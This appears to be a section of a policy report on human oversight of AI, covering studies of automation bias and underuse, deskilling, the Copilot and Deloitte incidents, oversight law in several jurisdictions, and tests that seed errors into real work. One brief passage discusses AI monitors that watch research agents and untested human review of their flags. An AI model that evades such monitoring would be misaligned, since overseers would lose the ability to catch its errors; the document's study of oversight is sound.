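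The amount of editing is harder to interpret. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) had junior doctors edit two summaries of each of 100 hospital admissions, one written by AI and one by the patient's own doctors. The editors did not know which was which and had three minutes for each summary. They changed 31.5% of the AI text and 44.8% of the doctors' text, which the researchers took as a sign that the AI summaries were better.

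Senior doctors then compared the edited versions and found that the AI versions were more complete but kept more false statements. They judged the human version freer of false statements in 26% of comparisons and the AI version in 9.5%. Most of the differences were slight, and the study used models from 2023, so current error rates may be much lower. Still, the edits alone would not have shown that the AI text needed more correction of false statements than it got.

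A more useful method is to follow a particular error and see who removes it. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports one invented statement in 50 AI drafts, which described a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors who worked from that draft deleted the statement, and the least experienced of the six left it in.

A deployer can also count how often people open the sources behind an answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that people who used the underlying evidence more tended to say they relied on the AI less. The count may therefore mostly identify people who were already sceptical. People may also open a source without checking it properly.

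It is easy to ask people how much they rely on the AI, but their answers are only a rough guide. In the same study, their answers correlated with how often they followed the AI's advice (r = 0.43), but explained only 18% of the variation in that behaviour.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 that tested overreliance. The researchers recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors got the original recommendations, while the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

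Doctors given the original recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, against 73.3% for those given recommendations containing errors. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 8 to 20. These scores include three cases in which both groups received the same advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the difference on the other three was about twice as large.

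An AI tool can mislead people even when its use is optional. In the study covered by NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, doctors could choose whether to consult the AI, and about 70% did.

The trial doesn't show that training is useless. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, points out that the trial had no group of untrained doctors, who might have done even worse. It also had no group without AI, so we can't tell whether doctors with faulty advice did worse than they would have alone.

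The dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues suggests that doctors are more likely to abandon a correct answer when they think a cited source supports the tool's wrong one. The doctors rated whether each source the tool cited supported its answer. When the tool was wrong, they kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases where they saw no support in its sources, but in only 8 of 23 where they thought at least one source supported the wrong answer.

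Those are small numbers, and the researchers did not randomly assign convincing sources to some answers and weak ones to others. It may be easier to find convincing sources for a tempting wrong answer. But these doctors had to look at and rate every source, which is more than most people do at work, so advising staff to "check the citations" is a weak safeguard.

People can also rely too much on an AI when it flags nothing. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers the AI had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included an unusually high share of cases with AI errors. An allergy omitted from the hospital's draft is a similar problem, because nothing in the draft prompts the doctor to think about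 it.

### Warnings, explanations and forced pauses

Warnings seem to help if they identify the doubtful answer. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomised trial in which 72 doctors with AI training could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases. Both groups saw deliberate errors in three of the cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each case. The researchers had derived these case ratings and traffic lights from three other language models.

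The doctors who saw the signals scored 7.6 points higher, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The improvement may be worth having, but its cause is unclear because the researchers tested the general accuracy figure and the traffic light together. The traffic light also gave the doctors new information, in effect a second opinion from three other models. A permanent banner saying that AI can make mistakes gives no such information, so this trial is not evidence that such a banner works.

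Explaining an AI's advice has had mixed results. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine, with help from an AI that gave wrong advice in half of the cases. For one group, the tool highlighted the words that most influenced its answer. Relative AI reliance was 39% with the highlights and 30% without them, a borderline statistically significant difference. Relative self-reliance was about the same, at 69% with them and 72% without. The highlights made people more willing to accept good advice but had no clear effect on how often they resisted bad advice.

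*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar null result for explanations in ordinary language. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, not a significant difference. Their overall score for appropriate reliance still rose by two to four points. Explanations had about the same effect on how often people followed the AI whether it was right or wrong, and if most of the advice is right, following it slightly more often raises the score. A supplier could therefore truthfully advertise that explanations improve appropriate reliance even though users catch no more errors.

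Another approach is to slow people down. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) varied the AI's behaviour according to the user's current trust in it, offering supporting explanations when trust was low and counterarguments or a forced pause when it was high. The pauses reduced overreliance. But it is hard for a deployer to know when trust is too high. If a hospital required a pause on every draft, it would also delay doctors who were already reading carefully, and the others might spend the time looking at something else.

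### The cost of underuse

In the study by Chanda and colleagues, doctors abandoned a right answer for the tool's wrong one 17 times, but rejected the tool's right answer and stayed wrong 61 times. Underuse therefore led to more wrong answers than overreliance did, even though the two measures were almost equal, because the tool was right far more often than it was wrong when it and the doctors disagreed.

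Sánchez describes an earlier randomised trial that suggests how large this loss might be. Fifty doctors worked through difficult written cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers suggested that some doctors wrote poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions, but did not test either explanation.

Written cases suit a language model because someone has already examined the patient and chosen what to include, so the gap could be smaller in a clinic. Even so, a hospital that looked only for overreliance would miss the problem, and might conclude from its doctors' independence that nothing was wrong.

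The hospital should sort wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected suggestions by the harm they could cause before it adds them up, because it can't tell from error counts alone which problem matters more. A wrongly rejected suggestion may lead only to an extra test and a wrongly accepted one to a patient's death, or the reverse may be true.

### Whether skills fade

Overreliance may also affect how well people work without the tool. The best-known evidence is a study of colonoscopy by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in August 2025. Four centres in Poland had introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen during the examination. The researchers compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without the AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction.

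According to Sánchez, doctors working without AI found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before AI was introduced and 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The fall was 6 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. But the researchers did not randomly assign doctors or patients. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned that factors other than AI may have influenced the result. For example, the patients examined without AI may have been different after the change.

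In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no such loss in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before the AI was introduced, with it, and after its removal. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
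|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After its removal, neither group differed significantly from its starting point.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing may explain the difference between the two studies. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, so any loss may be temporary. The Norwegian data are also consistent with a modest loss. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were 0.93 times the odds before, but the confidence interval extends down to 0.76.

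A hospital should care about a temporary loss of skill too, because its doctors will be out of practice when the tool fails. Mitchell and colleagues argue that deployers should have procedures to preserve staff's skills, but their position paper does not test any. There is also no good evidence yet on whether doctors who use a drafting tool become worse at writing notes or thinking through a case. Each hospital would have to measure this itself, which requires a record of how well its doctors wrote notes before they started using the tool.

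### West Midlands Police and Deloitte

In October 2025 Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group decided that supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv should not attend their team's November match against Aston Villa. The decision relied on intelligence from West Midlands Police. The police's evidence referred to a previous match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and the London club West Ham that never took place.

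The chief constable, Craig Guildford, at first told members of Parliament that the force had not used AI. He corrected this in a letter to the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee in January 2026. The match had come from Microsoft Copilot, a general AI assistant. Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, found several other inaccuracies in the force's evidence in a review for the Home Secretary. He attributed the force's approach to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports an existing view. Guildford retired later that month.

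Copilot's error was therefore only one part of a larger failure, and it's impossible to know whether the group would have decided differently without it. But the case shows a limit of the test that compares people's answers before and after AI advice. Schemmer and colleagues exclude cases in which the AI confirms a person's first answer, and the false match supported what the force already believed. An organisation that studied only disagreements between its staff and the AI would have missed this error. It would have needed to check a sample of the claims that nobody had questioned.

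Deloitte's mistake was easier to detect. Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid the consulting firm about A$440,000 to review the system that penalizes jobseekers, and published the report in mid-2025. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, then noticed that it cited nonexistent works. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

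In October the department published a corrected version, which disclosed that Deloitte had used a tool based on GPT-4o. Deloitte repaid the final instalment of its fee. The department said the report's substance and recommendations had not changed. That may be true, but readers have less reason to trust a conclusion when its author did not check the evidence for it.

The report passed through both Deloitte and the department before publication, and each may have assumed that the other would check the references. A small random check would probably have been enough. If one reference in ten is invented, the chance of finding at least one by looking up 20 of them is

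1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88, or 88%.

### Emotional dependence

NIST groups emotional entanglement with overreliance under Human-AI Configuration, but a deployer should measure them separately. A person can become emotionally dependent on a chatbot that never gives a wrong answer. The harm is that they withdraw from friends, lose sleep or can't cope when the service changes, and a catch rate doesn't measure any of these.

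Most of the available data comes from providers. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users and 0.03% of messages showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These figures depend on OpenAI's own definition and on how well it detects something rare, so they could be far too high or too low. Another provider with a different definition could report a much smaller share even if its users were no less dependent.

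Earlier that year, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a four-week trial with nearly 1,000 people. Participants who spent more time with the chatbot each day tended to report more loneliness and more emotional dependence. The researchers assigned participants to different kinds of conversation but did not control how long they used the chatbot, so it could be that lonely people use chatbots more, that chatbots make people lonelier, or both.

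In December 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personality and interact emotionally with users. Under the draft, providers would have to assess users' emotions and degree of dependence, and intervene if someone showed extreme emotion or signs of addiction. They would also have to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use and let them leave easily. If a user clearly spoke of suicide, a person would have to take over the conversation. Providers could not design a service with the goal of replacing users' social contacts or making users addicted.

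The two-hour reminder is easy to check, but it is a crude measure of dependence. Someone who talks to a companion app for twenty minutes whenever they feel anxious may be more dependent than someone who spends a day on a role-playing game. Assessing dependence properly requires the provider to analyse very private conversations, which creates a new risk for the people the rules are meant to protect.

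The hospital's drafting tool is unlikely to cause emotional dependence, but a chatbot that supports patients between therapy sessions might. The hospital could track how often and at what hours patients use the chatbot, though high use alone should not count as success or harm. It could also ask patients every few weeks about their sleep, their contact with other people and how they would feel if the service ended. A clinician should follow up on worrying answers.

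### A periodic review

To review overreliance on the drafting tool, the hospital needs a random sample of drafts, an independent check, something to compare the results with, and limits set in advance. It would carry out this review every three months under its risk record.

The hospital could begin by drawing 400 drafts at random from the log, with enough from each clinic and from night shifts to examine each group separately. Two experts check each draft against the rest of the patient's record and, where patients have agreed to it, a recording of the visit. They mark the major errors before they see the signed note, so that the doctor's decisions don't influence theirs. The hospital then compares the draft with the signed note to see which errors the doctor corrected and which correct statements she changed for the worse.

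Suppose the experts find major errors in 40 drafts, and the doctors had corrected 34 of them. The catch rate is 85%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 71% to 93%, so the true rate could be above the hospital's 90% limit for approval or below its 80% limit for switching off. To narrow the interval to about five points on either side, the hospital would need around 200 wrong drafts, which means checking about 2,000 drafts. Few hospitals could check that many every quarter, which is the main reason to add seeded errors.

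The hospital also needs a comparison group, because people make mistakes without AI too. In the emergency department study, the AI drafts had six omissions. Six doctors had written notes by hand for the same cases, and 21 of those 36 notes were missing the same item as the AI draft. Without the handwritten notes, a reviewer might have blamed all six omissions on the AI.

A hospital can get a comparison group by randomly choosing a few clinic days on which doctors write notes without the tool. The same experts check those notes without knowing how the doctors wrote them. If 3% of these notes contain a major error and only 2% of the signed AI notes do, the hospital still has an overreliance problem, but patients would be worse off if it removed the tool. If the hospital has a sample of notes from before the tool arrived, it can also compare them with the new unaided notes to see whether doctors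 can still work without the tool. Comparing doctors who like the tool with those who avoid it would be much less reliable, since they probably differ in other ways.

The table gives an example of a limit for each measure. The first three follow from the hospital's risk record.

| Measure | Result that leads to action | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate for major errors | Below 90% | More reading time and a new test within a month; below 80%, suspend the tool in that clinic |
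| False override rate | Above 5% | Ask doctors which correct statements they distrust and why |
| Residual error rate | Above 1% of notes | Look for the types of error that doctors miss most often |
| Drafts signed faster than anyone could read them | More than 5% in any clinic | Check that clinic's rota and draw a larger sample there |
| Major errors in notes written without the tool | Clearly more than before the tool arrived | Schedule more days without it |

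Someone who doesn't depend on the tool's success should run the review. Managers should not use its results to discipline individual doctors, because with only a few errors per doctor, most of the differences between doctors will be due to chance.

The hospital should also decide in advance how to treat uncertain results. If doctors had corrected only 31 of the 40 errors, or 78%, the true rate could still be above 80%. The hospital should suspend the tool in the clinic anyway and collect more evidence while doctors write their own notes, because patients would bear the risk if it kept using the tool while waiting for another quarter's data.

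## What effective human intervention requires

Before the hospital switches a suspended drafting tool back on, it has to decide what its doctors need in order to review drafts properly. *Human intervention* means that a person corrects, rejects, overrides or stops what an AI system does. Lawmakers and regulators have tried to define when a person has a real chance to intervene, and some of their tests are much easier than others to satisfy on paper.

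### The EU AI Act

*Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under paragraph 4, the provider must enable the people who oversee the system, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
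- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt

An inspector could test a stop button more easily than someone's awareness of automation bias, and that awareness may not change what people do. A recruiter may know that people trust rankings too much and still invite the top ten names to interview. Laux and Ruschemeier argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025) that the Act's awareness requirement is difficult to enforce, and that its focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias. They are right about context, because the provider can put a warning on the screen, but the employer decides how many applications the recruiter has to review in an hour.

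Article 26(2), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". It does not mention time. Enough time to do the job is surely part of the necessary support, but an employer could argue that a help desk counts as support too. Article 26(3) also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the oversight measures the provider has indicated.

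The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can lift this rule for police, migration, border and asylum work. If each person wrongly confirms 30% of false matches and they judge independently, both will confirm only 9% of them. The benefit shrinks if the second person can see that the first has already confirmed the match.

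### California and the United Kingdom

The EU requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. In California and the UK, human involvement can exempt a decision from the rules on automated decisions, so both have had to define what counts as real involvement.

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) cover technology that replaces human decision-making, or substantially replaces it, which means that the business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. Involvement counts only if the reviewer does all of the following:

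- knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision
- reviews and analyses the output and any other relevant information
- has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis

The agency first proposed a wider definition that also covered technology that substantially *facilitates* human decisions. It explained in its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* that it narrowed the definition to simplify compliance for businesses and bring the rules closer to those of other jurisdictions. It may revisit the definition later. For now, the rules don't cover a lender if an employee analyses each file, even if she agrees with the AI's score every time. They do apply if she clicks "approve" without opening the file, but an outsider would have trouble telling the two situations apart.

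UK data protection law now defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, explains what that means in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making. The reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point when the review can still affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
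- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision

The ICO expects reviewers to apply these criteria to every decision about a person. Spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count as human involvement either. The organisation should also keep a record of how the reviewer took part.

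This guidance is a draft. It will inform a statutory code of practice, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). *AdTech 3.0* (2026), the regulator's 13 November report on online advertising, still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

In *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO reports evidence suggesting that recruitment tools did more than support employers' decisions. Most of the employers it dealt with believed otherwise, because a manager looked at the scores and chose the candidates. In one case study, a tool rated candidates red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review all the scores, but she concentrated on the green candidates and only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button to reject the candidates.

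So one hiring round can include both kinds of decision, and the applicants who most need a second opinion are the least likely to get one. The employer can either have someone properly review every candidate or accept that the decisions are automated and provide the legal safeguards, including ways to contest a decision and obtain human intervention. With 5,000 applicants, the second option may be more honest. A hospital that wants AI to decide which referrals are urgent has less freedom to choose that option, because the UK restricts solely automated decisions based on health data to a few situations, such as explicit consent. The hospital might therefore be allowed to use the system only if its doctors really review those decisions.

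### Singapore's framework for AI agents

AI agents carry out tasks in several steps and can act on other systems, for example by sending emails or making payments. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. One of the framework's four parts is about making humans meaningfully accountable. The framework recommends that organisations decide at which checkpoints an agent needs a person's approval, such as before an irreversible action, and present each request in a form the person can easily understand.

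In Singapore, companies should also audit whether the oversight works, though no rule requires it. The audit is an important addition because the tests in the EU, California and the UK cover the reviewer's abilities and conduct, but not whether the deployer checks that reviews stop errors.

### What documents can and cannot show

Parts of each test can be checked from a policy, a training record or a system manual. Checking the rest requires watching reviewers at work or testing them.

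| Test | What documents can show | What only observation can show |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 14(4) | The system has an override function, a stop procedure and instructions | Whether overseers understand the output, resist automation bias and can stop the system in time |
| EU, Article 26(2) | Who the overseers are, what training they had and what authority they hold | Whether they are competent and have enough support |
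| California | The reviewer's training, formal authority and access to other information | Whether the reviewer analyses that information |
| UK | The reviewer's role and training, and whether review comes before the decision takes effect | Whether the reviewer really considers every case |
| Singapore | A list of checkpoints and the results of any audits | Whether people understand what they approve |

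Article 26(2) of the EU AI Act is the easiest requirement to satisfy with documents, because most of it concerns the person's competence, training and authority. The California and UK texts also cover what the person does, which a job description cannot prove. In the ICO's case study, for example, the manager ignored training material that was correct.

Logs can help, but they are better evidence that a review did not happen than that it did. The record the ICO wants is more useful if it includes the reviewer's reason for the decision, because a box marked "reviewed" adds almost nothing. Even a written reason is not proof of a review, since a hurried reviewer can paste in the tool's own explanation.

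### What a reviewer needs

Together, the tests imply that a reviewer needs knowledge, information, time and authority. The reviewer also needs an incentive to disagree with the system when it is wrong, but most of the tests omit this requirement.

Reviewers need to know both the subject and the system. An experienced radiologist may not know that a scan-reading tool performs badly on children, and an engineer who knows this can't read the scan. A new benefits officer who has learned the job by approving AI drafts may know neither the benefit rules nor the tool's typical errors. Training the officer in how the tool works would not replace the missing experience with claims.

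A reviewer may not have the relevant information, may not notice it or may misinterpret it, according to *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026). Suppose an AI tool drafts a letter refusing a benefit because the claimant earns too much. If the officer reviewing it sees only the letter, she can check whether it is consistent but not whether the tool read the payslips correctly. If the payslips are four clicks away, she may never look at them. If the screen shows "confidence: 92%", she may take this as the chance that the refusal is right, when the provider meant only that the tool could read the scanned page clearly.

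An overseer may have formal authority to intervene but find it hard to use. An officer may have the right to change a decision but need a supervisor's signature each time, or see the case only after the decision letter has gone out. A hospital ward's instructions for stopping a faulty system may require a call to an IT manager who doesn't work at night. Gaube and colleagues distinguish the overseer's capability to act from the feasibility of the action, which depends on factors such as cost, effort and the harm that stopping could do. A nurse who is allowed to shut down a medication system may reasonably hesitate because every patient on the ward depends on it.

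### Seventy-two seconds per decision

Whether a reviewer has enough time is the easiest condition to check, because it only takes arithmetic. If an officer has to review 400 draft decisions in an eight-hour day, she has

(8 × 3,600 seconds) ÷ 400 = 72 seconds for each.

That assumes she never takes a break. With an hour off for lunch and meetings, she has 63 seconds per letter. A 280-word letter takes about 70 seconds to read. Even without breaks, she would have time to proofread each letter but not to check the decision, because she would have only two seconds left to open the file, compare the evidence and decide.

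If a proper review takes five minutes, she can do 96 a day. Reviewing all 400 would take more than 33 hours, or just over four full-time officers. This may cancel the savings the office expected from the tool, so it should do the calculation before buying it.

An officer can also divide her time unevenly. If she spends 40 seconds on each of 340 routine drafts, she has a little over four minutes for each of the other 60. This works only if she can tell which 60 need closer review. Sorting by the tool's confidence would miss errors in drafts that it rates with high confidence. The 340 quick glances would also probably not count as meaningful involvement under the ICO's criteria.

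The average also overstates the attention each draft receives. Gaube and colleagues note that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring, so the 390th draft is unlikely to be read as carefully as the tenth.

### When overriding is penalised

If overriding a draft takes longer than accepting it, each error the officer corrects leaves her less time to look for others. Suppose that accepting a draft takes one click, while overriding it requires a form that takes six minutes. If she overrides 20 drafts in a day, she spends two hours on forms. She must then either finish 100 drafts short of her target of 400 or cut her reading time from 72 seconds per draft to 54.

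If a manager assesses reviewers on the number of cases they close, a reviewer who takes the time to catch wrong drafts will look worse than a colleague who accepts everything. This can happen even when the manager sincerely wants wrong drafts caught. Gaube and colleagues list productivity targets that reward rapid acceptance among the things that undermine oversight.

Blame can have the same effect. If the officer overrides a correct draft, the mistake is plainly hers, but if she accepts a wrong one, she can say that the system recommended it and that everyone else would have accepted it too.

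The ICO addressed this problem in a post summarised by the legal blog Data Protection Report (2019). The post advised that reviewers should be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding the system. It also recommended that monitoring reports flag reviewers who routinely agree with the system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output. The current draft does not list freedom from penalties among its criteria, though the ICO describes the list as non-exhaustive.

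A deployer could leave the time spent on overrides out of the target and ask officers for a short reason whether they accept or reject the draft, so that neither choice is much quicker. This would be better than a bonus for every override, which would lead officers to change correct decisions.

### Green's case against oversight mandates

Even if reviewers had all of this, they might not be able to do the job. Ben Green, a researcher on government algorithms, examined 41 policies on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues as follows:

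1. The policies allow governments to use algorithms in high-stakes decisions on the condition that a person oversees them.
2. Research shows that people cannot do this reliably. They follow bad advice, override good advice and have difficulty telling which is which.
3. The condition therefore gives little protection, but it makes the algorithm look safe.
4. Governments then adopt flawed tools without fixing them, and agencies and vendors can avoid responsibility for the results.

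In Green's words, which Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, quote, such policies "legitimize government uses of faulty and controversial algorithms".

A benefits agency that wants to buy a fraud-scoring tool with a poor record would have to defend the tool's accuracy if it made decisions alone. If a caseworker reviews the scores, the agency can answer that the caseworker decides every case. The US Department of Veterans Affairs gave a similar answer about its chat tools. If a family then wrongly loses its benefits, the agency can blame the caseworker, who had 72 seconds to look at the file. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

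Green's argument depends most on its second step, where "cannot" is too strong. In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, doctors who had the right answer usually kept it when the tool was wrong. Much of the research also uses short experiments with people who have little experience of the tool, so trained reviewers with enough time might do better. But Green does not need to show that review always fails. A government with no evidence that its reviewers catch errors has no good reason to treat their presence as a safeguard, and most oversight policies don't ask for such evidence.

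### What 106 studies found

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence on how well people and AI work together. This meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier studies, covers 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and both together.

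On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The combination did better than people alone, so AI usually helped the people who used it. But when the AI was the better of the two, adding a person tended to make the results worse.

The losses were in tasks where people had to decide between options, such as classifying an image or making a diagnosis. Tasks where people created something, such as a text, showed an average gain, but few of the results came from such tasks and the gain was not statistically significant. The combination also tended to outperform both the person and the AI alone when the person was better than the AI at the task, probably because people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong.

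A simple calculation shows how a reviewer can make a good system worse. Suppose an AI tool gets 10% of decisions wrong. The reviewer catches half of the errors and wrongly changes 10% of the correct decisions. The share of correct decisions after review is

(0.90 × 0.90) + (0.10 × 0.50) = 0.86,

compared with 0.90 without the reviewer. If every caught error becomes a correct decision, review improves accuracy only when

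error rate × catch rate > (1 − error rate) × false override rate.

At this catch rate, the reviewer does more good than harm only if they change fewer than 5.6% of the correct decisions. If the tool's error rate fell to 2%, that limit would drop to about 1%, so a more accurate tool needs a reviewer who is better at telling correct decisions from wrong ones.

All the experiments were done before July 2023, and the models have improved a great deal since. That probably makes the problem worse for reviewers, because human-AI combinations did badly when the AI was the better of the two, and it will now be better more often. The distinction between creative tasks and decisions is also less reassuring for the hospital than it looks, because writing a note is creative, but a doctor who receives a finished draft mostly has to decide whether it is right.

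Still, outperforming both the person alone and the AI alone is a high standard. Gaube and colleagues describe three levels of effective oversight. In a *handover*, the person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. In *error detection*, the person identifies bad output and decides whether to override it. In *synergy*, the most demanding level, the two together can outperform either alone. The meta-analysis shows that synergy is uncommon, but a reviewer can be worth having without it. For example, if a doctor introduces ten trivial mistakes into correct notes but catches one fatal drug error, patients are safer even though average accuracy falls.

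### Oversight as the work of an organisation

Gaube and colleagues answer some of Green's criticism by asking less of the individual reviewer. They define oversight as a deliberate activity, often carried out across an organisation, and judge it by whether it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Their framework separates the *task layer*, where people and the AI do the work, from the *oversight layer*, where people monitor that work and intervene. They also divide oversight into at least three kinds.

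*Real-time oversight* deals with single outputs, as when a doctor restores a missing allergy to a draft note. *Systemic oversight* involves looking for patterns across many outputs. For example, a safety officer who sees that the tool omits allergies from notes on consultations that used an interpreter can suspend it for those consultations or ask the provider to fix it. *Compliance oversight* involves enforcing laws and contracts. In each kind, people monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene, and the results affect what they monitor next. One person can have several roles, so the doctor who corrects a draft can also report the error to the safety officer.

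This division makes sense because some errors are invisible in a single case. A recruiter who reads one application can't see that a tool marks down women, but an analyst with 2,000 scores can. The analyst also has hours to look for errors instead of 72 seconds. But systemic oversight happens after decisions are made, so it doesn't help the people the tool has already harmed unless the organisation reopens their cases.

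The framework came out of a research seminar in Germany in the summer of 2025. Gaube and colleagues turned it into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. The hiring example exposed a risk that two overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. This shows that the template helps people spot flaws in a plan, but nobody has yet shown that organisations that use it catch more errors.

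Kandikatla and Radeljić instead match the amount of human control to the risk. For low-risk work, such as processing reports of non-serious side effects in a clinical trial, the AI would work alone and pass on the cases it could not handle. For riskier work, a person would review the outputs or have the final say. This saves reviewers' time for the cases that matter most, but it doesn't answer Green's objection. If people can't do the checking, requiring more of it for dangerous systems relies on review most where its failure would do the most harm.

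### Systems that should not be used

Green proposes replacing human oversight with *institutional oversight*. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed human role works. The public would then review that justification through a democratic process, and the agency could not adopt the algorithm without approval. For example, an agency could not cite caseworkers' review to justify buying an algorithm unless it had evidence that they could catch the algorithm's errors.

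Gaube and colleagues leave open which legal or design responses are warranted when oversight can't work. They note that some scholars doubt whether meaningful oversight can make lethal autonomous weapons ethically defensible.

The main argument against a strict rule is that people make mistakes too. If a benefits office gives up a tool that is wrong 5% of the time and goes back to officers who are wrong 8% of the time, more claimants will receive a wrong decision. But this argument justifies using the tool only if the office has measured both rates, and if the tool's errors are no more harmful and no harder to appeal than the officers'.

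A deployer can also change the task so that it depends less on review. Suppose the tool would approve 340 of the day's 400 claims and refuse 60. The office could let the approvals through and have an officer decide the 60 from the evidence, without seeing the tool's draft. At five minutes each, the 60 would take five hours. She would soon realise that the tool would have refused every claim she received, so the office should mix in 20 that it would have approved. That brings the total to six hours and 40 minutes, which fits into her day. The office would have to accept the cost of some wrong approvals, and in the UK it would have to treat the unreviewed approvals as solely automated decisions.

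## Testing whether reviewers catch errors and can stop the system

A benefits officer who has five minutes for each claim and the authority to change any decision may still approve wrong refusals. The benefits office won't know unless it tests her. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, with empirical tests, which take far more resources.

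Such tests seem to be rare, even at the companies that build the most capable models. These companies use AI monitors to watch AI agents doing research, and employees review what the monitors flag. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that nobody has yet run, or at least published, a comparable test of those employees. Anthropic had not extensively evaluated its human review step, and OpenAI listed reliability standards for reviewers as future work.

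### Planting errors in normal work

The most direct test is the one the hospital's risk record relies on, which uses seeded errors. For the drafting tool, it could go like this:

1. List the errors the tool really makes, using near-miss reports and the experts' quarterly sample, and sort them by type and severity. The types should include additions (a finding nobody made), omissions (a missing allergy) and changes (10 mg turned into 100 mg).
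2. Put the errors into real drafts, one per draft. Two experts check that each error is truly wrong, that the doctor has the information to notice it, and that the altered passage reads like the rest.
3. Mix the altered drafts at random into normal work, across clinics and shifts. Sixty among 3,000 drafts would be one in fifty.
4. Tell the doctors that tests take place, but not when or in which drafts. Someone outside the clinic keeps the list.
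5. Hold back each altered note when the doctor signs it. Tell her about the error at once, restore the correct text, and release the note only after she has confirmed it.
6. Calculate the catch rate from the altered drafts and the false override rate from drafts that experts have found to be correct.

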